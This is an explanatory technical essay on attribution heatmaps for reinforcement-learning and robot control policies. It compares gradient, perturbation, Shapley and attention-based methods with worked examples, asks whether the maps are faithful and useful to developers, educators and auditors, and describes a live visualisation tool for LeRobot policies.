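# Attribution Heatmaps for Learned Control Policies: Are They Faithful, and Do They Help Developers, Educators and Auditors?

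## Policies, heatmaps and what makes an explanation faithful, plausible or useful

A learned control policy is a neural network that chooses a machine's next action from what the machine observes. The observation might be a game screen, a camera image or a list of joint angles, and the action might be a button press, a steering angle or a gripper movement. Engineers train such a network rather than write its rules, and a person can learn almost nothing from the trained weights (the numbers that training adjusts) about why a car braked or a robot arm swung left. Attribution heatmaps are a popular attempt to explain such actions. Software gives each part of the input image a score, meant to measure how much that part contributed to a chosen output of the network, and draws the scores as colours over the image. Research papers often call the result a saliency map. Some systems draw it while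 the policy is running.

Judging such a picture takes some vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the field that studies how machines can learn to act by trial and error.

### Policies, rewards and values

Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes the standard loop. At each time step, the agent (the game player, robot or car) receives the state of its environment, picks an action and gets a number called the reward. The environment then moves to a new state, partly because of the action. A state contains everything the agent needs in order to choose. An observation is what the sensors deliver, which is often less than the full state. For example, a robot's camera has a limited field of view, and one frame of a video game does not show which way the ball is moving. The policy is the rule that picks the action. It is written $\pi(a \mid s)$,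 the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with the observation replacing $s$ when the agent cannot see everything.

Rewards mark events as good or bad for the task, and the designer chooses them. Santana's toy case is a rabbit on a grid of four cells. The rabbit moves east and gets nothing, moves north onto a carrot for +10, then moves west into a hazard for −100. Training aims to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

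$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the rabbit's three moves are worth 0 + 9 − 81 = −72, carrot included.

Many agents also learn to predict the return. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the return an agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ first and then follows $\pi$. The advantage is the difference between them, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a network that estimates the state value and the advantages separately. On an empty stretch of road in a racing game, the state value can be high while every advantage is near zero, because steering left or right makes no difference there.

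Whoever makes a heatmap has to choose which number it explains. Some agents compute a value for every available action and take the action with the highest value. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that each action value mixes how good the situation is with how good the action is. A bright patch may therefore mark something that makes the whole situation promising but has no bearing on whether the agent moves left or right.

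Many robot policies are trained without a reward. *LeRobot* (2026), which describes an open-source library for robot learning, presents behaviour cloning as the practical alternative to designing a reward. People demonstrate the task, and the network learns to reproduce their actions. Many of these policies predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) explains that the robot can execute the first part of a chunk, take a new image and predict again, and notes that several different action sequences may suit the same observation. A cloned policy needs no state value or action value, so its heatmap has to explain the movement commands, often a whole chunk of them at once.

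### Why a policy is harder to explain than a classifier

A control policy's output moves the camera, the ball or the car and so affects the policy's next input, whereas an image classifier's label has no effect on the next photograph. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how this can make a cloned policy's errors compound. Suppose the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations its teacher met. If errors didn't affect later inputs, the expected number of errors over $T$ steps would be $T\epsilon$. But one error can put the robot in a situation that no demonstration covered, where it errs again, and the expected number can reach $T^2\epsilon$. With $\epsilon$ = 0.001 and 100 steps, the expected number rises from 0.1 to as many as 10. An explanation that is right about the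 demonstrated situations may therefore have little bearing on the ones where the robot fails.

Delayed reward also limits what a heatmap can explain. The textbook chapter *RL intro* lists it as one of the two most important distinguishing features of reinforcement learning, since an action can affect the next situation and, through it, every later reward. In Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, strong agents repeatedly send the ball at one spot until they have cut a tunnel. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) describes how the ball then slips through and bounces between the ceiling and the top of the wall, which earns points quickly. The agent may therefore move the paddle to set up play that has not happened yet, but a heatmap can only colour pixels that are already on the screen.

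### How heatmaps came to be used on agents

Attribution heatmaps began with photographs. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) ranked the pixels of an image by their influence on a classifier's score for one class, such as "dog". *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used a more hands-on method, covering parts of the image to see how the classifier's output changed.

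Researchers soon applied both ideas to game-playing agents. Wang and colleagues used the method of Simonyan and colleagues on a network that plays the racing game Enduro, and *Graying the black box* (2016), an early attempt to visualise what Atari agents had learned, mentions those maps. Greydanus and colleagues instead blurred small regions of the screen and drew one map for the choice of action (in blue) and another for the state value (in red). Atari games suited this work well because the screen is the observation and anyone can see what a sensible player should care about.

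Heatmap methods moved from image classifiers to control policies with little change, but researchers now use them to answer broader questions. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, observe that a classifier's heatmap concerns one label for one image, whereas researchers use an agent's heatmaps to judge its behaviour and internal representations across many frames. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counted 176 works that explain a whole policy, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 that explain a sequence of actions. Saulières suspects that the scarcity of sequence explanations reflects the influence of classifier research.

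### The cube and the fixture

In this invented example, a robot arm has learned by behaviour cloning to pick up a red cube. The demonstrators moved the objects around the table between recordings, but for convenience they always placed the cube a hand's width to the left of a grey support fixture. The recordings therefore perfectly fit "go to the cube", "go to the spot a hand's width left of the fixture", and any blend of the two. The trained policy succeeds nearly every time, and its heatmap highlights the cube.

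A heatmap that highlights the cube could come from a policy that finds the cube by sight or from one that steers by the fixture. An onlooker concludes the first, but if the policy steers by the fixture, the gripper will miss the cube the first time somebody moves the fixture. Such a policy could still produce this heatmap if, for instance, the software scored only the command that closes the gripper, which does depend on the cube, and not the sideways movement that got the gripper there.

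### Faithful, plausible and useful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper about language software, urged researchers to separate two qualities that many papers had conflated. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model actually reached its output. (Jacovi and Goldberg credit both definitions to earlier work by Herman and by Wiegreffe and Pinter.) A policy's heatmap is faithful to the extent that it accurately shows what the policy's computation depends on for the chosen output in the pictured situation. For example, a heatmap can accurately show what the gripper command depends on without showing what the steering command depends on.

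Usefulness is separate from faithfulness and plausibility. A heatmap is useful if it measurably improves how well a particular person does a particular task, so any claim that a heatmap is useful needs to name both.

If the arm is steering by the fixture, but a heatmap meant to explain the steering highlights the cube, the heatmap is plausible but unfaithful. It looks right because a person would look at the cube. Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst one when the stakes are legal. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. The judge would be wary of an absurd explanation, but a convincing one invites over-trust, meaning more reliance than its accuracy warrants.

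A heatmap can also be faithful and look wrong. Greydanus and colleagues deliberately created such a case by adding "hint pixels" to the top of each Atari frame, a small pattern encoding the move that an expert agent was most likely to make. An agent trained on those frames can play by reading the hints. A faithful heatmap of that agent would have to highlight a seemingly meaningless strip at the edge of the screen and leave the ball and paddle dark. Many viewers would conclude that the heatmap software was broken, even though it was correctly showing the policy's reliance on the hints.

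The Enduro example shows how a heatmap can be faithful but useless. Suppose a developer wants to know why the car swerved left but has only a heatmap of the state value. The map highlights the road ahead, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and it may be entirely accurate about what the value estimate depends on. But it doesn't explain the swerve, because the state value is one number for the whole situation and cannot favour left over right. In the network that Wang and colleagues built, only the advantages determine which action is chosen.

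A heatmap can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that colours random meaningful words whenever its output is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve, even though the heatmap by design contains nothing true about how the model works. Better performance by users therefore does not prove faithfulness. Asking people whether the heatmap looks right does not prove it either, because that measures plausibility, and people who already knew what the model depended on would not need the explanation.

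Two things complicate tests of faithfulness. The first is that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation simpler than the network leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a search for strictly faithful explanations will only ever turn up counterexamples. It is more practical to ask whether a heatmap is faithful enough for a particular model on a particular range of inputs. The second is specific to heatmaps. Giving each region its own score assumes that regions contribute independently, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg identify in this kind of work without endorsing it. A policy that steers by the gap between cube and fixture violates this assumption, because the gap is a relation between the two objects and separate scores cannot represent it.

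Usefulness is easier to measure in principle, but Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, complain that studies often rely on ratings of how clear or satisfying an explanation felt. They would rather test whether people can use the explanation to predict the agent's next action, pick its goal from a list, or say what would have to change for the agent to act differently. These are different skills, and a viewer might predict the arm's next ten moves correctly but still be wrong about whether its target is the cube or a place beside the fixture. Many proposed methods have never been tested with people. Saulières counted 238 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, of which 55 included a user study.

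Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, separating faithful from functional reasoning in driving policies that write out their reasoning before they act. Written reasoning is functional if it improves the policy's own driving, whereas a heatmap is useful if it helps the person looking at it.

### What developers, educators and auditors ask

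Gyevnar and Towers argue that an explanation built for debugging may do nothing to help an end user decide how far to trust the agent. The same heatmap of the arm can therefore be useful to one reader but not another.

A developer wants to know what is broken. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stresses that explanations for developers should be actionable, meaning that they help improve the policy. For the arm, a good explanation would lead someone to record new demonstrations with the fixture in other places. A developer can tolerate a heatmap that is often wrong if it suggests faults worth checking and the checks take little effort.

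An educator wants to know what a learner understands after seeing a heatmap. Students who have watched the highlighted cube for ten minutes may say that they see how the robot works. The educator can test this by asking them to predict, on paper, where the arm will go if the fixture is removed. A plausible but unfaithful heatmap does direct harm here because it teaches students something false about the robot.

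An auditor needs to know which claims they can sign. The term "auditor" covers several jobs. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) reports that IEEE P7001, a technical standard, treats safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses as separate groups of people who need explanations. An auditor can easily sign a statement that this software produced this heatmap from this version of the policy. A factory owner wants assurance that the arm will find the cube wherever the fixture stands, but that claim is about situations the heatmap never showed.

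People move between these roles. The *Scoresheet* describes interviews in which people took different viewpoints at different times, including those of roles other than their own. A developer who found a heatmap good enough for finding bugs may put it in a safety file a month later.

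## How a heatmap is computed from a policy

Every method for computing a heatmap explains one number that the policy produces from its input. Choosing a different number can give a quite different heatmap for the same policy and frame, so a heatmap is hard to interpret unless its maker says which number it explains.

### Which number to explain

A game-playing agent offers several candidates: the state value and, for each available move, an action value, an advantage and a probability. Networks that output probabilities usually get them in two steps. The last layer produces one unrestricted number per action, known as a logit, and a function called softmax converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

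$$P(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Only the differences between logits matter. Adding 5 to every logit leaves every probability as it was.

The candidates can differ greatly in scale. For an agent trained on Seaquest, a submarine game, Wang and colleagues report an average state value of about 15, while the best action was worth on average only about 0.04 more than the second best. Suppose some part of the screen shifts every action value by 0.15, which is 1% of the average state value. The shift is nearly four times the gap between the best two actions, but it doesn't change which action the agent chooses. A heatmap of the chosen action's value would still highlight that part of the screen.

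For a robot arm that outputs an action chunk, a heatmap can explain a single command, such as the gripper's sideways speed. Several recent methods instead reduce the whole chunk to one number, which limits what the heatmap can show.

### Gradients

The gradient of a number $f$ with respect to a pixel $x_i$, written $\partial f/\partial x_i$, is the rate at which $f$ changes as that pixel changes slightly. Wang and colleagues plotted the absolute value of this rate at every pixel, once for the state value, $|\nabla_s V(s)|$, and once for the advantage of the best action, $|\nabla_s A(s,a^*)|$. In Enduro, the advantage map was nearly blank on an open road and lit up when a car appeared directly ahead.

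Gradients take little computation. The software runs the network forward once, then works back through the layers with the chain rule, which gives the rate at which the output changes with each pixel, for all pixels at once. One map therefore takes roughly two passes through the network, however large the image.

A gradient is limited because it describes only the effect of tiny changes. When a policy gives an action a probability near 1, such changes barely affect that probability, because the slope of a probability $P$ with respect to its own logit is $P(1-P)$, which is 0.25 at $P = 0.5$ but only 0.001 at $P = 0.999$. Greydanus and colleagues also object that the pixel changes a gradient describes need not correspond to anything that could appear on the screen.

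Integrated gradients deal with the flat-slope problem by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline image $x'$ to the real image $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference in $F$ between the two images. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) applies this method to robots that follow written directions. There, $F$ measures how strongly the model supports the action sequence it produced, and the baseline is a corrupted version of the robot's observation. The choice of baseline strongly affects the scores, because any pixel with the same value in both images scores exactly zero. With an all-black baseline, a black object therefore scores zero even if the policy relies on it.

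For a robot's movements, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, average the actions in a chunk into one vector $u$ and score

$$s = u \cdot \text{sg}\!\left(\frac{u}{\lVert u \rVert}\right)$$

where sg tells the software to treat the direction of $u$ as fixed while it takes the gradient. (The published formula also has a tiny constant to prevent division by zero.) This sounds like explaining the direction the robot chose. But the gradient of $s$ is the same as the gradient of $\lVert u \rVert$, the length of the average movement. The map therefore marks pixels that would make the movement longer or shorter, and a pixel that would only turn it scores zero. For the arm that may be steering by a fixture, the developer wants to know what sets the direction, so a map of the sideways command would be a better choice.

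### Blurring one patch at a time

Perturbation methods change part of the image and run the policy again. Greydanus and colleagues blur a small region around pixel $(i,j)$ of the current frame $I_t$:

$$I'_t = I_t \odot (1 - M_{ij}) + \text{blur}(I_t) \odot M_{ij}$$

Here $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $M_{ij}$ is a soft spot that is strongest at $(i,j)$ and fades with distance. If the ball is in the spot, the policy gets a smudge instead of a ball and is less certain where it is. The region's score is half the squared change in the logits $z$:

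$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z(I) - z(I')\rVert^2$$

Replacing $z$ with the state value gives a separate map for that.

They used frames of 80 × 80 pixels and scored every fifth pixel in each direction. A map therefore takes 257 runs of the network, one on the original frame and one on each of 256 blurred copies. Their network outputs the logits and the state value together, so the same runs provide the scores for both maps. Software then stretches the 16 × 16 grid of scores to cover the full screen.

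Squaring discards the sign, so a region that favoured the chosen action looks the same as one that counted against it. The method also blurs only the current frame, but these agents have a memory. An agent that remembers where the ball was may hardly react when the ball disappears from one frame, so the ball can be dark on the map because the agent already knew enough about it.

### Three actions and two regions

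Suppose an agent assigns three actions the values (2, 1, 0) and picks the first. Hiding region A lowers every value by 1, to (1, 0, −1), and the agent still picks the first action. Hiding region B changes the values to (1, 2, 0), and the agent switches to the second.

The squared-change score, applied to these three outputs, ranks A higher:

$$S_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(1^2 + 1^2 + 1^2) = 1.5 \qquad S_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(1^2 + 1^2 + 0^2) = 1.0$$

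The ranking depends on which number is used. In this table, the state value is the value of the best action, which is right for an agent that always picks the best action. The probabilities come from a softmax over the action values.

| Number explained | Nothing hidden | A hidden | B hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| State value | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Value of first action | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage of first action | 0 | 0 | −1 |
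| Probability of first action | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

A state-value map would highlight only A. A map of the first action's value would colour both regions equally. Only a map of that action's advantage or probability would highlight only B, the region that determines the move.

Greydanus and colleagues could have squared the change in probabilities instead of logits, but found that logits gave sharper maps. With probabilities, A would score 0 and B about 0.18. I expect the logit map to be worse here for someone asking why the agent chose this action. But the choice depends on what the reader wants to know, because a drop in every action value is real information about the situation.

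Puri, Verma and colleagues designed a method for this problem. In *Explain Your Move* (2019), they illustrate it with a chess position in which the engine Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps Black's rook and queen. Removing White's queen lowers the value of every move, so older methods highlight that queen, although it has no part in the trap. They also highlight a black pawn, because removing it makes a different bishop move more attractive.

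Their method, SARFA, hides a region as before but scores the result differently. It first measures how far the chosen action's softmax probability falls, $\Delta p$. It then sets the chosen action aside, computes a softmax over the remaining actions, and measures how much those probabilities changed relative to each other. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The score is the harmonic mean of $\Delta p$ and a term $K$ that shrinks as the other actions are reshuffled:

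$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}} \qquad S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

A harmonic mean is low whenever either ingredient is low.

For region A, the first action's probability is $e^2/(e^2+e^1+e^0) = 0.665$ before and $e^1/(e^1+e^0+e^{-1}) = 0.665$ after. So $\Delta p = 0$ and the score is 0. For region B the arithmetic runs as follows:

- The first action's probability falls to $e^1/(e^1+e^2+e^0) = 0.245$, so $\Delta p = 0.665 - 0.245 = 0.420$.
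- The other two actions had values (1, 0), which a softmax turns into (0.731, 0.269). They now have values (2, 0), which become (0.881, 0.119).
- The divergence is $0.881\ln\frac{0.881}{0.731} + 0.119\ln\frac{0.119}{0.269} \approx 0.067$, so $K = 1/1.067 = 0.937$.
- The score is $2 \times 0.937 \times 0.420 / (0.937 + 0.420) \approx 0.58$.

SARFA needs only the action values and costs as many runs as there are regions to hide. (An appendix by Huber and colleagues prints $K$ as the divergence itself, which would reward what the term should penalise, so anyone writing their own version should use the formula above.)

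The penalty can wrongly lower an object's score when the object matters because it rules out an action. Suppose a driving policy assigns a value of 2 to steering right, 1 to braking and 0 to steering left, because an obstacle blocks the left. Hiding the obstacle raises the value of steering left to 5. The probability of steering right falls by 0.62, much more than for region B, but the order of the other two actions also reverses, so $K$ drops to 0.45 and the obstacle scores only 0.52. The heatmap therefore shows the obstacle as dimmer than B, even though the obstacle is the reason the car steers right.

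SARFA scores also depend on the scale of the action values. When the values of two actions differ by 0.04, as in Seaquest, softmax gives the actions probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. If perturbing a region makes the other action preferred by the same margin, $\Delta p$ is 0.02 and the region's score is about 0.04.

### What counts as hiding something

There is no neutral way to remove an object from a picture. A grey square adds edges and a colour, and Greydanus and colleagues note that it might make a classifier more confident that it is looking at an elephant. Filling a region with black works in many Atari games because the background is nearly black, but a black rectangle on a kitchen table is a new object. Blur avoids hard edges but barely changes the middle of a large area of one colour. If a robot arm steers by a large, plain grey fixture, blurring the fixture's centre has almost no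 effect on the image, so the centre stays dark on the map. *VLA-Trace* (2026) tests robot policies with both a black fill and a coarse mosaic and averages the effects, which at least makes the result less dependent on one choice. Huber and colleagues concluded from their benchmark that a map shows sensitivity to a particular kind of perturbation.

Patch size also affects the scores. A patch smaller than the cube leaves part of the cube visible, perhaps enough for the policy to find it, so the cube may score low everywhere. A patch large enough to cover both cube and fixture gives them a single score. Atrey and colleagues describe a way to avoid these problems in Atari, where software can recognise each object by its fixed appearance and mask the whole object. This is rarely as easy with real camera images.

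*ActGaze* (2026), which uses masking to find the image regions that matter for precise robot manipulation, warns that other regions or camera views may compensate for what the mask removes. This can completely hide the policy's dependence on the masked region. The paper also warns that masked images may differ from anything in the training data, in which case the policy may be reacting to the unfamiliar image instead of the missing information. Many robot policies start from random noise, so *ActGaze* uses the same noise for the clean and masked images. Otherwise the action could change by chance alone.

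Hiding many regions at random helps with the compensation problem. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, do this for vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Each of $N$ random masks keeps a patch with probability $p$ and blurs it otherwise. The method records the squared change in the predicted action, $\delta_k = \lVert \hat a_k - a^* \rVert^2$, and averages it over the masks that hid patch $i$:

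$$S_i = \frac{1}{N(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\delta_k\,(1 - m_{k,i})$$

where $m_{k,i}$ is 1 if mask $k$ kept the patch and 0 if not. Unlike a score based on the length of the movement, $\delta_k$ registers a change of direction.

These averages can be above zero even for patches that don't affect the action. Suppose only the cube matters, hiding it changes the action by 1, and each mask hides each patch with probability one half. The cube scores 1, but a patch of bare wall still scores 0.5, because half of the masks that hid the wall also hid the cube. Colouring the raw scores would make the wall look half as important as the cube.

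Scoring each frame takes $N$ extra runs. To save time, Zhang and colleagues can score only every few frames and interpolate the maps in between, so some frames of the resulting video show a blend of two neighbouring maps.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For a heatmap, the players are parts of the input, and the winnings $v(C)$ are the number being explained when the policy knows only the parts in the set $C$. Part $i$ of $n$ gets

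$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

where $F$ is the set of all parts. In words, reveal the parts one by one in every possible order, and average the change that part $i$ makes when its turn comes. The scores add up to the difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing.

Two hypothetical versions of the robot arm show the benefit of this. The first can find its target from either the cube or the fixture alone, while the second needs both. Let $v$ be 1 if the arm moves to the right place and 0 if it doesn't.

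| Policy | Neither visible | One visible | Both visible | Score from hiding one | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either object is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 each | 0.5 each |
| Needs both objects | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 each | 0.5 each |

Shapley values detect both cues in the either-or policy, which hiding one object at a time misses. However, the two policies get identical Shapley values but fail in different circumstances. If someone covers the fixture, only the either-or arm still works.

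*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) used Shapley values to explain how well an agent performs. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three targets: the probability of an action, the return the agent actually gets, and the return someone predicts it will get. To explain an action's probability, they average it over the states the agent tends to visit that match the known features, which avoids covering parts of the input with artificial patches. To explain the return, they withhold features in one state, let the agent act normally in all others, and see how the expected return changes.

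Summing over every subset is impractical because the number of subsets doubles with each added part. A 16 × 16 grid of patches has $2^{256}$ of them, or about $10^{77}$. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) outlined how to estimate the sum by sampling but did not test the idea. Beechey and Şimşek instead train one network to predict $v(C)$ and another to output all the Shapley values for a state, so each explanation is quick to compute after training. They prove that an ideal version of the second network would be exact, but a trained network only approximates it, and its errors become errors in the explanation.

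### Why attention weights are not attributions

Many recent robot policies use a Transformer, a type of network that represents each image patch and each piece of the instruction as a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, each token gathers information from the others. Token $i$ receives $\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$, where $v_j$ is a vector computed from token $j$ and the attention weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to 1. The network already computes these weights, so drawing them over the image takes little extra computation.

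The practice is common. For example, *WorldGuide* (2026), a paper on robot policies, shows attention maps that give the background little weight and concludes that the model has "strong immunity to visual distractor noise". This conclusion does not follow from the weights, for several reasons.

A patch's contribution depends on both its weight and the length of the vector that the weight multiplies. A patch with weight 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a patch with weight 0.1 and a vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5. For this reason, *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) measures the weighted vectors rather than the weights when it compares how much images, instructions and robot state contribute to a policy's actions.

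After the first layer, each token also contains information from other tokens, so it no longer represents a single patch. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured the consequences in a small six-layer language model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with a blank and compared the attention weights with each replacement's effect on the correct answer. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last.

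Finally, an attention weight does not depend on which action is being explained. The weights are the same whether the question is about "left" or "right", so an attention map cannot separate what favours one from what favours the other. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) found that the actions in a chunk attend to the image and instruction in nearly identical ways, even though the actions differ.

Zhao and colleagues changed how the late layers of a robot policy combine their updates, without editing the attention map. Masking the target object then changed the internal representation of the action by 8.7% instead of 5.6%, so the policy's dependence on the object had grown by about half. The attention maps looked almost the same before and after this change to the layers.

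Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed, addresses the mixing of tokens. Each layer also passes every token's own content straight through, so rollout averages the layer's attention matrix $W_l$ with the identity matrix $I$ and multiplies the results across all $L$ layers:

$$\hat A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I \qquad R = \hat A_L \cdots \hat A_2 \hat A_1$$

Suppose that in layer 1 the cube's token attends only to the fixture, and in layer 2 the action's token attends only to the cube. The raw weights in layer 2 are 1 for the cube and 0 for the fixture. Rollout assigns 0.25 to each and leaves 0.5 with the action token itself. The fixture's nonzero score correctly reflects that information about it could have reached the action token through the cube's token.

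In the verb experiment, rollout raised the last-layer correlation from 0.29 to 0.71. With a different model that judged the sentiment of film reviews, its correlation with gradients was 0.13, against 0.09 for raw attention. Rollout still ignores the size of the vectors and has no term for the chosen output. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout's scores do not depend on which class a classifier favours. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) notes that "influence" in a rollout map means influence within the rollout approximation, which may differ from what happens inside the network.

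### Weighting attention by gradients

Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient makes the heatmap depend on the chosen output. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) takes $F$ to be the logit of the robot's selected action and computes $\max(0,\ a_{ij}\,\partial F/\partial a_{ij})$ for each link between a word and an image patch. A link scores highly if it has a large weight and increasing that weight would raise the logit. *Do Navigation VLA Models Ground What They Are Told?* (2026) instead uses the absolute gradient for most of its models, so its maps can highlight patches that count against the action, which the method of Yao and colleagues would not highlight.

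Robot policies that refine their actions in steps need further machinery. Such a policy starts with random noise in place of an action chunk and improves it repeatedly, consulting the image and instruction at every step. Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026), in *GRAF-VLA*, present a method for these policies and apply it to Evo-1, which produces 50 future actions in 32 refinement steps. They explain the sum of the squared outputs over all the steps:

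$$\phi = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\lVert f_\theta(Z_t, C, t)\rVert^2$$

Here $Z_t$ is the partly refined action chunk, $C$ contains the tokens for the images, instruction and robot state, and $f_\theta$ is the part of the network that refines the actions. The software treats each $Z_t$ as fixed, so a single backward pass covers all 32 steps. The backward pass therefore misses any influence that an image region has on a later step through its effect on an earlier one.

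The map then takes shape in four stages:

1. In every layer, the method multiplies the attention weights by their gradients and keeps the positive results. It combines the parallel sets of attention weights in each layer (the "heads"), giving more say to those where the gradients and the attention agree.
2. It follows these scores through the 14 layers that process the images and instruction, and separately through the 8 blocks where the action tokens consult the result. Layers count for more if their gradients are large and if they come later in the network.
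3. It rescales the two sets of scores to a common spread and adds them, with a weight of 0.9 on the image-and-instruction layers and 0.1 on the action blocks.
4. It converts the scores of the image tokens into shares that sum to 1, arranges them in a 16 × 16 grid for each camera and smooths the grid over the picture.

A separate calculation, multiplying each input by its gradient, covers the robot's state, such as its joint or gripper readings.

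GRAF-VLA's speed is an advantage because blurring 256 patches one by one would take 256 runs of a 32-step policy, or 8,192 refinement steps, for one camera image. In tests, hiding the regions that GRAF-VLA ranked highest disrupted the robot far more than hiding random ones, although a simpler attention-only method did about as well on one of the two benchmarks.

This choice of $\phi$ understates the influence of regions that affect outputs near zero, because its gradient multiplies each output's gradient by the output itself. Suppose that at some step the network outputs 3 for forward and 0 for sideways. A region that raises the forward output at a rate of 0.1 changes $\phi$ at a rate of 2 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.6, while a region that raises the sideways output at the same rate changes $\phi$ at a rate of 2 × 0 × 0.1 = 0. If the policy relies on the fixture to keep the arm from drifting sideways,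 the fixture gets no attribution from this step. In practice, the sideways outputs at 32 noisy steps are rarely all zero, so the fixture would probably be too dim in the heatmap rather than absent.

The shares in the last stage also don't show how much the policy relies on the camera overall. They sum to 1 whether it relies on the image heavily or hardly at all, and the rescaling before that stage stretches small differences as well as large ones. A patch's brightness therefore shows only how it compares with the rest of the image.

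Agrawal and colleagues chose the settings by trying many values and keeping those that did best in masking and insertion trials, which used different random seeds from the final tests. For the image-and-instruction layers, the setting that favors later layers was 0.3 on one benchmark and 0.9 on the other. This setting is in an exponent, so small changes have a large effect. Before gradients are factored in, the last of the 14 layers outweighs the first by a factor of about 50 in one case and about 120,000 in the other.

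Some GRAF-VLA maps highlight empty corners of the image. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to a known tendency of vision Transformers to store information about the whole scene in the tokens of uninformative patches, but they have not tested this explanation directly. If it is right, the policy relies on scene information stored in the corner token, and the map wrongly marks the corner's pixels as important. The same problem can affect any method that scores tokens deep inside a network and then displays the scores over the patches where those tokens started.

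## What a live display shows and what it leaves out

A live display adds several steps between the scores and the viewer. Software captures numbers inside the network while the robot works, reduces them to a grid, rescales and enlarges the grid, colours it, blends it with the camera image, and then waits for the policy to run again. Every step loses information, and the resulting picture usually doesn't show that anything is missing.

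*lerobot_attention_visualizer*, an open-source add-on for the LeRobot library, is a convenient example because it works with several common policies. While the policy controls the arm, the tool streams each camera's raw image, a heatmap and a blend of the two. Its developers built it for debugging vision-language-action models on real hardware. A user can check by eye whether the model is "locked onto the block, the gripper, or a stray cable". The developers recommend it to people who suspect that a problem lies in the visual grounding (how the policy connects the task to what the camera sees) rather than in the action expert (the part of the network that produces movements).

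### Where the tool captures its numbers

Suppose the camera takes a 640 × 480 picture of the red cube and the grey fixture, and the instruction is "pick up the red cube". The policy is SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model designed to run on cheap hardware (Shukor, Aubakirova et al., 2025). Its vision encoder turns the picture into 64 tokens. A language model combines them with tokens for the instruction and one token for the robot's joint readings. The action expert uses the result to produce a chunk of 50 actions.

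For SmolVLA and the larger pi-zero models (π0, π0.5 and π0-fast), the tool draws attention rollout across the layers of the vision encoder only. It leaves out the language model that follows, which has 18 layers in OpenTau's version of pi-zero, compared with 27 in the vision encoder.

ACT is a smaller policy that takes no written instruction. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes how an image network, ResNet-18, reduces each picture to a grid of 15 × 20 cells, with 512 numbers per cell. A Transformer then computes the actions from these numbers and the joint positions. For ACT, the tool draws the strength of the ResNet-18 activations in each cell, so the heatmap shows no attention, although the stream has "attention" in its name.

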